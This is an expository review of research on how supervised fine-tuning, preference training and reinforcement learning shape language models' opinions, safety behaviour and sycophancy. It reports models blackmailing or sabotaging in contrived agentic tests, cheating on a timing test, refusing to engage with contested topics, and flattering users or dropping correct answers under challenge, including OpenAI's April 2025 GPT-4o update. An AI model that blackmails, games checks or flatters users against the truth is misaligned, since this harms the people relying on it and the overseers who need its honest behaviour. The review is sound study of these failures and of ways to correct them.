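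Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen often improved without it. They propose that stronger models benefit more from random rewards because fewer wrong answers are reinforced when most answers are right. A Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model improved under random rewards, while a smaller, possibly contaminated Qwen model did not improve as much. The Qwen result suggests that having seen the test problems is not enough to produce the gains. The Llama result doesn't show that the gains can occur without such exposure, because that model's base and teacher had also seen MATH-500 problems.

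Mao and colleagues found gains from random rewards on synthetic problems, which the models could not have memorised. They also ran a two-by-two experiment with two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved on to more carefully selected data. They trained each checkpoint on its own responses and, separately, on the other's, with the same random rewards for both learners. The table gives the average accuracy gain over 16 runs, in percentage points.

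| Responses written by | Earlier checkpoint learns | Later checkpoint learns |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical responses and rewards, so the quality of the responses can't be the whole explanation. As in the lightning example, there is no single way to split the effect between the two causes. Of the 13.1-point difference between the smallest and largest gains, the change of responses accounts for 2.3 points if it comes before the change of learner and 9.2 if it comes after. Individual runs also varied widely. The later checkpoint started at 13.5% and reached 80% in one run, though its average gain on those responses was only 4.5 points.

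An untrained model can serve as a second control if researchers test it fairly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for reporting lower starting scores than those in official releases or standardised tests. Shao's team itself reported, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4% without training. Part of the apparent gain from training may therefore come from using a poor prompt in the initial test.

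All these experiments concern mathematics. An equivalent control for preference training would use the same pairs of responses but choose each winner at random. This would separate the effect of people's judgements from the effect of further training on those responses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, considers the dispute over random rewards unresolved because the competing studies use different prompts, clipping and models.

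## Values and safety behaviour: supervised fine-tuning or preference training

Experiments on Llama and Qwen models suggest that SFT sets the opinions a model expresses and that preference training rarely changes them. Google DeepMind found that Gemini models behaved about as safely after SFT alone as after full post-training. In Olmo 3, however, preference training reversed part of the safety behaviour that SFT had produced. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because preference training mainly changes the qualities that differ between the two responses in a pair, and those qualities vary from dataset to dataset.

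"Values" here means the opinions and priorities that a model's responses express. Researchers can measure these without deciding whether a model holds values in any deeper sense.

### How supervised fine-tuning changes a model's opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured models' opinions at checkpoints during training. They took 550 questions from PRISM, a dataset of value-guided conversations, with 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The model answered every question five times at each checkpoint, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. They averaged these probabilities to get the shares of support, opposition and neutrality for each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand and agreed with 92%.

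The team trained four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For SFT they used either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions.

Both datasets changed the models' opinions anyway. WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers on immigration by 0.38, and the share nearly reached its peak within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 but raised the supportive share by 0.15. These shifts match the training data. Among examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

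Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the "neutral" WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals or near-refusals, while only 38% gave a balanced account. A model that learned neutrality from WildChat may therefore have learned mostly to avoid the subject.

### Why ordinary preference data changed little

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models with PPO, DPO or SimPO on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They conclude that this caused "minimal to no value drift".

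That claim is slightly stronger than the paper's figures support. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20. These shifts are smaller than the 0.38 from SFT on WildChat but larger than the 0.15 from SFT on Alpaca on the topic of immigration. DPO's largest shift on the three topics in the same table was a fall of 0.13 in neutral answers on abortion. It is more accurate to say that preference training usually changed opinions less than SFT did and seldom reversed them.

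Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the preference data was the cause. They measured the difference in stance between the preferred and rejected responses in each pair, which they call the value gap, and found that it was small in most pairs. The responses differed mainly in style, tone and length.

In the formula for the best policy, the final balance between two stances depends on their balance in the SFT model, which is the reference model here, and on the difference between their scores. If both responses in most pairs take the same stance, the labels carry almost no information about how stances should score. If the stances score equally, the trained model keeps the SFT model's balance at any β. PPO's reward model could still favour one stance without support from the labels, since reward models inherit some preferences from the language models they are initialised from.

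### Preference pairs that differ in stance

Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large value gap between paired responses to test whether the data or the algorithms explained the small shifts. For each of 9,453 prompts, another language model wrote one response that supported a position and one that opposed it. The researchers labelled the supportive response as better in one version of the dataset and the opposing response as better in the other.

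The table shows the change in the share of Llama 3 3B's answers that took the stance the labels favoured. Each column is for a different SFT dataset used before preference training.

| Topic | Favoured stance | PPO after WildChat | DPO after WildChat | SimPO after WildChat | PPO after Alpaca | DPO after Alpaca | SimPO after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
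| Immigration | Oppose | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Abortion | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Progressive economic policy | Support | −0.02 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Progressive economic policy | Oppose | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Preference training can change a model's opinions a great deal when the paired responses express different opinions. The WildChat model's answers on abortion were mostly neutral before DPO, and DPO moved most of them to whichever side the labels favoured.

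Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values learned in SFT. This describes the WildChat model well but not the Alpaca model, where PPO moved answers towards the opposing stance by up to 0.54, and by more than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. The Alpaca figures need some caution because the paper prints identical shifts for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B after Alpaca. Two different models are unlikely to produce identical shifts, so one set is probably a copying error.

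The researchers attribute this stability to the KL penalty. When they varied β, a large value kept the policy near the SFT model, while a smaller one allowed larger shifts. This is another reason not to treat the stability as a property of PPO, since it depends on how strong a penalty the developer chooses and on the starting model.

Different learning rates also weaken the comparison between algorithms. Bhatia and colleagues trained DPO with a learning rate of 0.00001, and PPO and SimPO with one 20 times lower. Each value follows common practice for its method, but the difference could explain much of the gap between DPO and SimPO, which learned from the same fixed pairs. The team instead attributes SimPO's small shifts to its target margin, although changing the margin made little difference. SimPO's developers had credited a low learning rate, among other things, for keeping their policy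 close to its starting point.

Some of the paper's statements about DPO also need correcting. The main text says support for immigration rose by 0.46 with opposing labels. According to the appendix, support fell by 0.06 and opposition rose by 0.46, as intended. The main text also calls this a partial shift and concludes that DPO mainly amplifies stances the SFT model already favours. But 0.46 is not far below the 0.53 for supportive labels, and on six of the 11 topics DPO moved the WildChat model further with opposing labels than with supportive ones. On some of those six, though, support may have had less room to rise.

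The paper also reverses the effect of β in DPO, stating that smaller values keep the policy closer to the reference model. In the DPO loss, a smaller β requires the policy to move further from the reference model to fit the same labels. A short training run could behave differently because β also multiplies each update, but the paper's statement is not a safe guide to setting β.

The SFT model does anchor the result in a simpler way, because the same preference training leads to different results from different starting points. Suppose the preference stage adds 2 to the log-odds of a stance. If the SFT model took that stance in 50% of its answers, the share rises to 88%. If it took the stance in 10%, the share rises to only 45%, so the model still takes the other side more often.

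### Gemini after supervised fine-tuning alone

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) examines safety behaviour in commercial models, rather than opinions on immigration in small open ones. Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash using only Gemini's own SFT data. They compared these with the released models, which had also been through the later stages, including reinforcement learning.

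The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- **Dilemmas.** How often the model made the wrong choice in an ethical dilemma, and how often it seemed aware that it was in a test.
- **Refusals.** How often it answered harmful requests unsafely, and how often it refused harmless requests that looked harmful.
- **Cheating.** How often it cheated when asked to speed up a program measured by a timing script that it was not allowed to edit.
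- **Ordinary use.** How often unwanted behaviours appeared in its reasoning and answers to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

The SFT-only models and the released models had very similar scores. This surprised the team, which had expected the later stages to matter more. It now considers SFT a good stage at which to intervene in Gemini's behaviour.

The researchers published the claim as an informal update, do not extend it to other model families, and warn that it may not hold for future Gemini versions. Language models scored many of the tests, and the researchers expect many false positives among the behaviours flagged in the user prompts.

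Gemini's later stages, as Google ran them, made little net difference to these scores, but they might have changed safety behaviour with other data or rewards. The design also does not separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, and the team credits the combination of the two.

### Deleting examples and replacing the teacher's responses

If SFT produces an unwanted behaviour, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show it. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reports that this often works surprisingly poorly, and investigates why with three traits that Gemini had after SFT and some other models lacked:

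- **Date confusion.** Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises documents dated 2026.
- **Blackmail.** In a highly contrived test, the model has the opportunity to blackmail someone to get its way.
- **Negative emotion.** Gemini's answers express distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on different sets of responses to them. One set was Olmo's original responses, generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each generated another.

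Date confusion and blackmail persisted in Flash when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when Flash was trained on the Olmo data. The results with Kimi and GLM as teachers followed the same pattern. Since the base model and the prompts were the same, the teacher's responses must have caused the difference. Negative emotion, by contrast, declined when the prompts changed, whichever model had answered them, so it probably depends on something in Gemini's own SFT prompts or the responses to them.

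The team then narrowed down which responses mattered. For date confusion, they selected the 7% of prompts where either set of responses mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 5% where either set involved role-play. The table shows the results of treating these prompts differently from the rest.

| Selected 5–7% of prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini responses | Olmo responses | Present |
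| Olmo responses | Gemini responses | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini responses | Present |

Deleting the selected prompts barely reduced the trait, while replacing their responses removed it. Without the date examples, Flash has no direct guidance on how to treat a document from 2026, and the remaining 93% of Gemini responses still lead it to the same behaviour. Replacing the selected responses with Olmo's gives Flash several hundred examples of treating such dates normally. The selected Gemini responses are enough to produce date confusion in an otherwise Olmo-trained model, but they are not necessary, because other Gemini responses can produce it too. The earlier experiments on rewriting SFT data also found that replacement and deletion had different effects.

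The evidence on blackmail is less specific, because almost every subset of the data that the researchers tried affected it. One such subset was the 89 prompts where one of the models had refused, less than 1% of the data. The researchers suspect that Gemini's tendency to role-play carries over into the test, but role-play examples were clearly not the only ones that affected blackmail.

It is also unclear how the remaining examples transmit the trait. They may contain milder versions of it that a filter misses, or Gemini 3 Flash may learn a general character from Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses and fill in the missing parts. The researchers consider subliminal learning unlikely, because it requires teacher and student to start from the same initial weights, and these two models did not.

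Flash acquired date confusion during SFT, but its teacher already had it. The experiments do not show how the teacher acquired it, which could have been through its own SFT data or through reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind suggests deliberately giving a teacher a desirable behaviour through reinforcement learning and then passing it on through SFT.

### Olmo 3 became safer, then less safe

Ai2 released every stage of Olmo 3, so outsiders can follow its behaviour through training. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tested the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model at five points: as the base model, then after each of SFT on reasoning, SFT on instructions, DPO, and reinforcement learning. Conmy and Engels also worked on the Gemini comparison.

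Their test has 43,960 questions, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other. A language model rated how strongly Olmo's answer favoured or opposed each of the two values. The researchers counted the more favoured value as the winner of each question, then used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into one score per value.

The scores changed most during instruction SFT and DPO. Safety-related values, such as sensitivity to trauma, rose during instruction SFT, which included examples meant to teach safety. They fell again during DPO, while values such as luxury and goal orientation rose. Safety was not a high priority in the final model. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* separately found that DPO on Olmo's preference data made models more likely to comply with some harmful requests.

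Reinforcement learning changed Olmo's scores least. Sun and colleagues suspect this is because it rewarded only checkable answers. Such rewards can still affect safety, since training on arithmetic made the small OLMo 2 models discussed earlier refuse less often.

Most of the change during DPO came from Olmo refusing less. For some values, a refusal counts as the answer that most strongly favours the value, so a model that starts complying with more requests will seem to care less about many values at once. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (July 2026), the fuller write-up, describes a second version of the test without refusals. In that version, the changes in values still correlated with the values' links to refusal, though less strongly, so Olmo may also have become less cautious more broadly.

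Sun and colleagues could predict the changes from the preference data without running DPO:

1. For each pair, they subtracted the SFT model's activations on the rejected response from its activations on the preferred one.
2. For each value, they used example answers to find a direction in the same space that represents favouring that value.
3. They measured how far the average difference between responses pointed in each value's direction, and ranked the values by the result.

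The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.741. The method probably detected little more than the fall in refusals, and the researchers call their wider results on prediction "somewhat inconclusive". But the prediction used only the SFT model and the preference pairs, so the differences within the pairs already indicated the change. Likelihood displacement, which can lower refusals even when the labels favour them, may also have contributed to the fall.

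Olmo's developers did not intend to teach it to refuse less. Their pairs mostly ranked a larger model's response above a smaller one's. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a test that shows how important this contrast is. Further SFT on the larger model's responses alone made the reasoning version of Olmo worse on every benchmark tested. DPO on the same responses, paired with weaker ones from a 600-million-parameter model, improved its mathematics and coding. DPO teaches a model whatever distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one, including differences the developers did not intend.

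### How the findings fit together

Preference training changed Olmo's refusals because the paired responses differed in ways relevant to refusal. In the standard runs of Bhatia and colleagues, it changed opinions little because the paired responses rarely differed in opinion. Both results can be explained without assuming that SFT is deeper or more permanent than preference training.

The two studies may have found the same effect. In the UltraFeedback runs that Bhatia and colleagues tabulate, neutral answers became less common in all nine combinations of algorithm and topic, by 0.05 to 0.24. WildChat's neutral examples were mostly refusals, so part of this decline may come from models refusing less, which the stance measure would register as a small change in opinion. The researchers did not count refusals in the models' answers, so this is a conjecture, but it fits the earlier result that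 small OLMo 2 models refused less after DPO on UltraFeedback.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They adapted 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. For each of 49 of these values, they found 4,000 preference pairs in which one response clearly followed the value better. They ran DPO on each set separately, and also trained models with SFT on synthetic responses that followed one value. Both methods consistently moved all four base models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, towards the chosen value.

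The pairs came from public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, so these datasets do contain pairs that can teach values. But such pairs are a minority and may conflict with each other. Sun and colleagues found that removing opposing pairs had an effect: DPO on only the less safe half of Anthropic's helpfulness data made Olmo less safe than DPO on all of it. Similarly, SFT on the safer half of WildChat made Olmo safer than SFT on the full dataset.

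The Gemini result is harder to interpret because Google has not published the data and rewards behind the later training stages. Those stages may have done little to reward or penalise safety behaviour, or their rewards may have pushed it in opposing directions that cancelled out. Either would explain why the SFT-only models scored similarly to the released ones.

Safety behaviour from preference training can also survive later training, so the persistence that Bhatia and colleagues observed after SFT is not unique to SFT. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used DPO to train models to avoid harmful actions when using software tools, then used DPO again to make them more helpful. The models kept most of the safety gain. Across all training configurations, safer models were generally less helpful, and a linear relationship accounted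 for 77% of the variation.

### Which alignment data carries over to new situations

A model can behave well in situations like its training data and badly elsewhere. Anthropic saw this in Claude 4, which sometimes used blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests that gave it a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause and compared remedies, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and their base models.

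They concluded that the safety training had a gap, because nearly all of it consisted of chat conversations, while the tests had the model act on its own with software tools. They argue that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about AI systems that misbehave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

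The researchers tried to correct the misbehaviour with SFT on examples of the right behaviour in similar scenarios. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses, all of which rejected the unethical option. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse, perhaps because that reward model was also inaccurate in such scenarios.

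The reasons given in the responses made a larger difference. The researchers used extra instructions to make the model discuss its ethical obligations as it declined, then removed the instructions before training. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

Three million tokens of ethical advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the tests. In the advice data, which looked much less like the tests, a user asks for help with an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution. The model also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour that neither dataset was designed for. Most of the benefit depended on a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour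 rate was 19%.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| No additional data | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action chosen | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action with ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, without the final rewriting | 19% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, full method | About 1% |

Some of the useful data contained no conversations. Before SFT, Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The training changed the model's default behaviour in situations that SFT did not cover.

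Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that a model can fall back on more than its pretraining in situations it was not trained for. Flash blackmailed after learning from Gemini's responses but not after learning from the Olmo data, so its base model alone did not determine the outcome. In both companies' experiments, though, the model's behaviour in an untrained situation depended on training about other things, which helps explain why deleting the obvious examples has so little effect.

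The choice of values can also matter. Liu and colleagues found that training a model on one value changes how it treats others. Similarity between the values' written descriptions hardly predicted these side effects (a rank correlation of 0.05), while similarity between the model's activations when it applied the values predicted them better (0.45). They also trained Qwen 3 8B on 64 different sets of six values. When the values in a set had more similar activations, the resulting model was less easily swayed by a misleading earlier message.

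Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether the improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. They took four versions of a Haiku-sized model, three of which had learned from the constitutional documents, and trained them all on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The three kept their advantage over the fourth, which also improved. Adding descriptions of unused software tools to the training tasks made misbehaviour in the tests fall somewhat faster. The researchers do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

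The team ran most of its comparisons with SFT because it is quick to repeat, but reports that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. For Claude, the content and variety of the safety data seem to have mattered more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. The evidence comes from one company's models and tests, and the team does not fully understand why the documents and stories work.

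## Sycophancy: labellers, reward model or optimiser

A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user's false belief, for example by dropping a correct answer because the user doubts it. The usual explanation, that RLHF teaches models to agree because people like to hear agreement, is partly right. Labellers sometimes choose the response that supports a mistake, and optimisation can then make such responses more common. But some models are sycophantic before preference training begins, and training on preference pairs that no person had labelled made Olmo 3 more sycophantic.

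In the lightning example, answer B is sycophantic because it accepts the user's myth. At least five things, alone or together, could lead a model to give such answers.

| Possible source | How it would work | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Writers on the web often go along with each other | Sycophancy before any post-training |
| SFT data | Example responses defer to the user | A rise between the base model and the SFT checkpoint |
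| Labellers | People choose agreement over correction | Labels that favour false claims |
| Reward model | It scores agreement higher than the labels justify | Scores that depart from labellers' choices |
| Optimiser | It makes high-scoring agreement more common | A rise with stronger optimisation of a fixed reward |

### Early evidence

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published the first large set of measurements of sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In a typical prompt, a user says she is a language researcher, gives her opinion of her field, and asks whether the assistant agrees with a claim about it. Larger models took the user's side much more often. The effect was present before any RLHF, and the number of RLHF steps made little difference, so reinforcement learning cannot have been its main cause.

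OpenAI's base models behaved differently on one of the same tests. The blog post *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* reports that the base model davinci took the user's side 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Larger base models were no more sycophantic. The fine-tuned text-davinci-002 was sycophantic, although OpenAI had trained it without reinforcement learning. Some readers of the post wondered whether Anthropic's zero-step model was a base model or had already been trained to imitate a polite assistant. The 2022 paper's wording suggests it was a base model. If so, the two companies' base models differed, perhaps because of their pretraining text.

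Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in preference data. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for several forms of sycophancy:

- **Feedback:** praising a text more when the user claims to like it
- **Challenge:** abandoning a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?"
- **Answer:** moving towards an answer that the user suggests
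- **Mimicry:** repeating the user's mistake, such as naming the wrong poet

All five assistants were sycophantic. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions when challenged.

The researchers then had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 qualities, and used the results to predict which response the labellers had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single quality changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Labellers also favoured truthful responses. The analysis did not separate true beliefs from false ones, so part of the effect may come from labellers favouring responses that agreed with users who were correct.

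Optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell. In an older 52-billion-parameter model trained against a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry sycophancy showed no clear trend. The reward model alone therefore did not determine whether sycophancy rose or fell. The starting model, the prompts and the optimiser also differed between these tests.

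Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining and SFT also contribute. Sharma and colleagues add that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, but Claude 2's reward model did not.

In a cleaner test of the reward model, they put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation before the model scored it, and again selected the best of n responses. The selected responses were less sycophantic than those selected without the request. Only the scores had changed, so the ordinary scores must have ranked some sycophantic responses above less sycophantic ones.

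In a last experiment, on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the false response, but for the hardest misconceptions the false response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without fact-checking tools also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. This suggests that more labels of the same kind would not fully correct the reward model.

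### From labellers' choices to a more sycophantic policy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when a bias in the labels makes the policy more sycophantic. The formulas below use this report's β, which is 1 divided by the paper's β.

Let g(y) be 1 if response y agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal policy under the KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Its share of sycophantic responses is therefore the reference model's average of g · exp(r/β), divided by Z, and Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the original share, which is the average of g, gives

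change in share = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, taken over the reference model's responses. It is positive if sycophantic responses tend to have a high exponentiated reward. In the lightning example at β = 1, the average of the product is 0.3 × e² = 2.22 and the product of the averages is 0.3 × 3.88 = 1.17, so the covariance is 1.05. Dividing it by 3.88 gives 0.27, the rise in B's share from 30% to 57%.

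The same change can be written as

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the reference model's share of sycophantic responses, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) among sycophantic and other responses. The starting model matters here through p. If it gave answer B only 1% of the time, with the other two answers in their original proportions, the same reward at β = 1 would raise B's share only to 3%.

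When optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies to

change in share ≈ p(1 − p) · (mean reward of sycophantic responses − mean reward of the others) / β

B scores 2, while A and C average 0.71 when weighted by how often the reference model produces them. The gap is 1.29, so at β = 10 the predicted rise is 0.21 × 1.29 / 10 = 0.027, which matches the exact value.

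The difference in mean score between sycophantic and corrective responses can mispredict the effect of strong optimisation. Suppose half of a model's responses are sycophantic and all score 1, while the other half are corrections, of which 90% score 0 and 10% score 5. Corrections average only 0.5, so weak optimisation (β = 10) raises the sycophantic share slightly, from 50% to 51%. Strong optimisation (β = 1) makes the few corrections that score 5 much more likely, and the sycophantic share falls to 15%. Rare high-scoring sycophantic responses could instead raise that share.

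The mean reward gap can finally be traced to the labellers' preferences. With unlimited data that fit the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' reward scores equals the labellers' log-odds of preferring one to the other. The mean reward gap therefore equals their average log-odds of preferring a sycophantic response to a non-sycophantic one. In the lightning example, the log-odds are 1 for B over A and 3 for B over C. A and C make up 6/7 and 1/7 of the non-sycophantic responses, so the weighted average is again 1.29.

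This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine tenths of the sycophantic responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so weak optimisation would reduce sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from rising. It subtracts β · log(m₁/m₀) from the score of every sycophantic response whenever m₁ exceeds m₀. At β = 1, that lowers B's score from 2 to 0.87 and returns its share to 30%, the level before optimisation. The correction does not reduce sycophancy below that level. It also requires reliably detecting when a response agrees with a false belief, and Shapira and colleagues did not try it in training.

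### How often reward models favour agreement

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the responses supporting the user had the higher mean score. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

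This also means that the reward models scored correction higher than sycophancy on most prompts. Whether optimisation raises sycophancy overall depends on how many prompts have a gap in each direction, how large the gaps are, and how the starting model behaves.

The measurement has some weaknesses. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone or length, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for either. Some of their prompts also contain no false belief. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one of the published examples asks for the model's favourite colour.

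The researchers next tested whether the gaps predict the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n to an SFT model that had not been used to measure the gap. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Only n changed, so the optimisation pressure caused the shift, and the reward model's scores determined its direction.

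The evidence on PPO is weaker. A PPO-trained version of the same SFT model was more sycophantic than the SFT model. The checkpoint's name suggests that its developers used the method of *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), which trains its own reward model to score segments of a response. If so, the policy was not trained with any of the three reward models that the researchers had measured. The researchers also had no control run with the same PPO settings and a reward that was neutral about agreement, so the increase could have come from the labels, the reward model or the way PPO used it.

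The theory also assumes a reward model that can represent any set of scores and an optimiser that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models inherit some preferences from the language models they are built on, as the comparison of Llama and Gemma showed, so a gap in the scores doesn't prove that the labellers were biased. None of the experiments retrained a reward model on changed labels, which would directly test whether labeller bias causes the gap.

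### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that its developers had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May 2025, it gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data, among others. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

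The covariance formula applies to any reward, whether or not it comes from comparisons, and shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores correction 1 point above agreement, and the user ratings score agreement 2 points above correction. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, correction leads by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, agreement leads by 0.2. The policy would become less sycophantic under the first weighting and more so under the second, although neither signal had changed.

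These numbers are invented, because OpenAI published neither the weights nor the scores. Its account is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it, since OpenAI wrote only that each change had looked beneficial on its own and "may have played a part" in combination. If the changes interacted, the amount of sycophancy attributed to each would depend on the order in which they were added, and OpenAI has not reported retraining the model with any one of them left out.

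Memory is a plausible contributor to sycophancy that involves neither labellers nor an optimiser. OpenAI saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later work at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a broad effect in a controlled test that placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's question. Without any training, the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, including GPT-4o. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

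OpenAI's tests before the release could not have settled the question either. None of them tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but those trials relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please raters would tend to pass. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

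### What human labels and written rubrics reward

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also returned to the preference data, this time separating valid claims from invalid ones. A language model graded how much each response agreed with the user. The researchers then calculated the share of pairs where the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share where it was the less agreeable one.

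| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was therefore appropriate, which weakens Sharma and colleagues' case from HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's users, however, strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that labels are most biased when people judge responses to their own prompts, because they may believe the mistaken claim in the prompt. But people judged responses to their own prompts in both Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, so this alone cannot explain the gap between the two.

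A reward model could still learn to favour sycophancy from sound labels. If most claims in the data are valid, the response that agrees is usually better, and the reward model may extend this preference for agreement to false claims that the data seldom cover. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train models on the labels.

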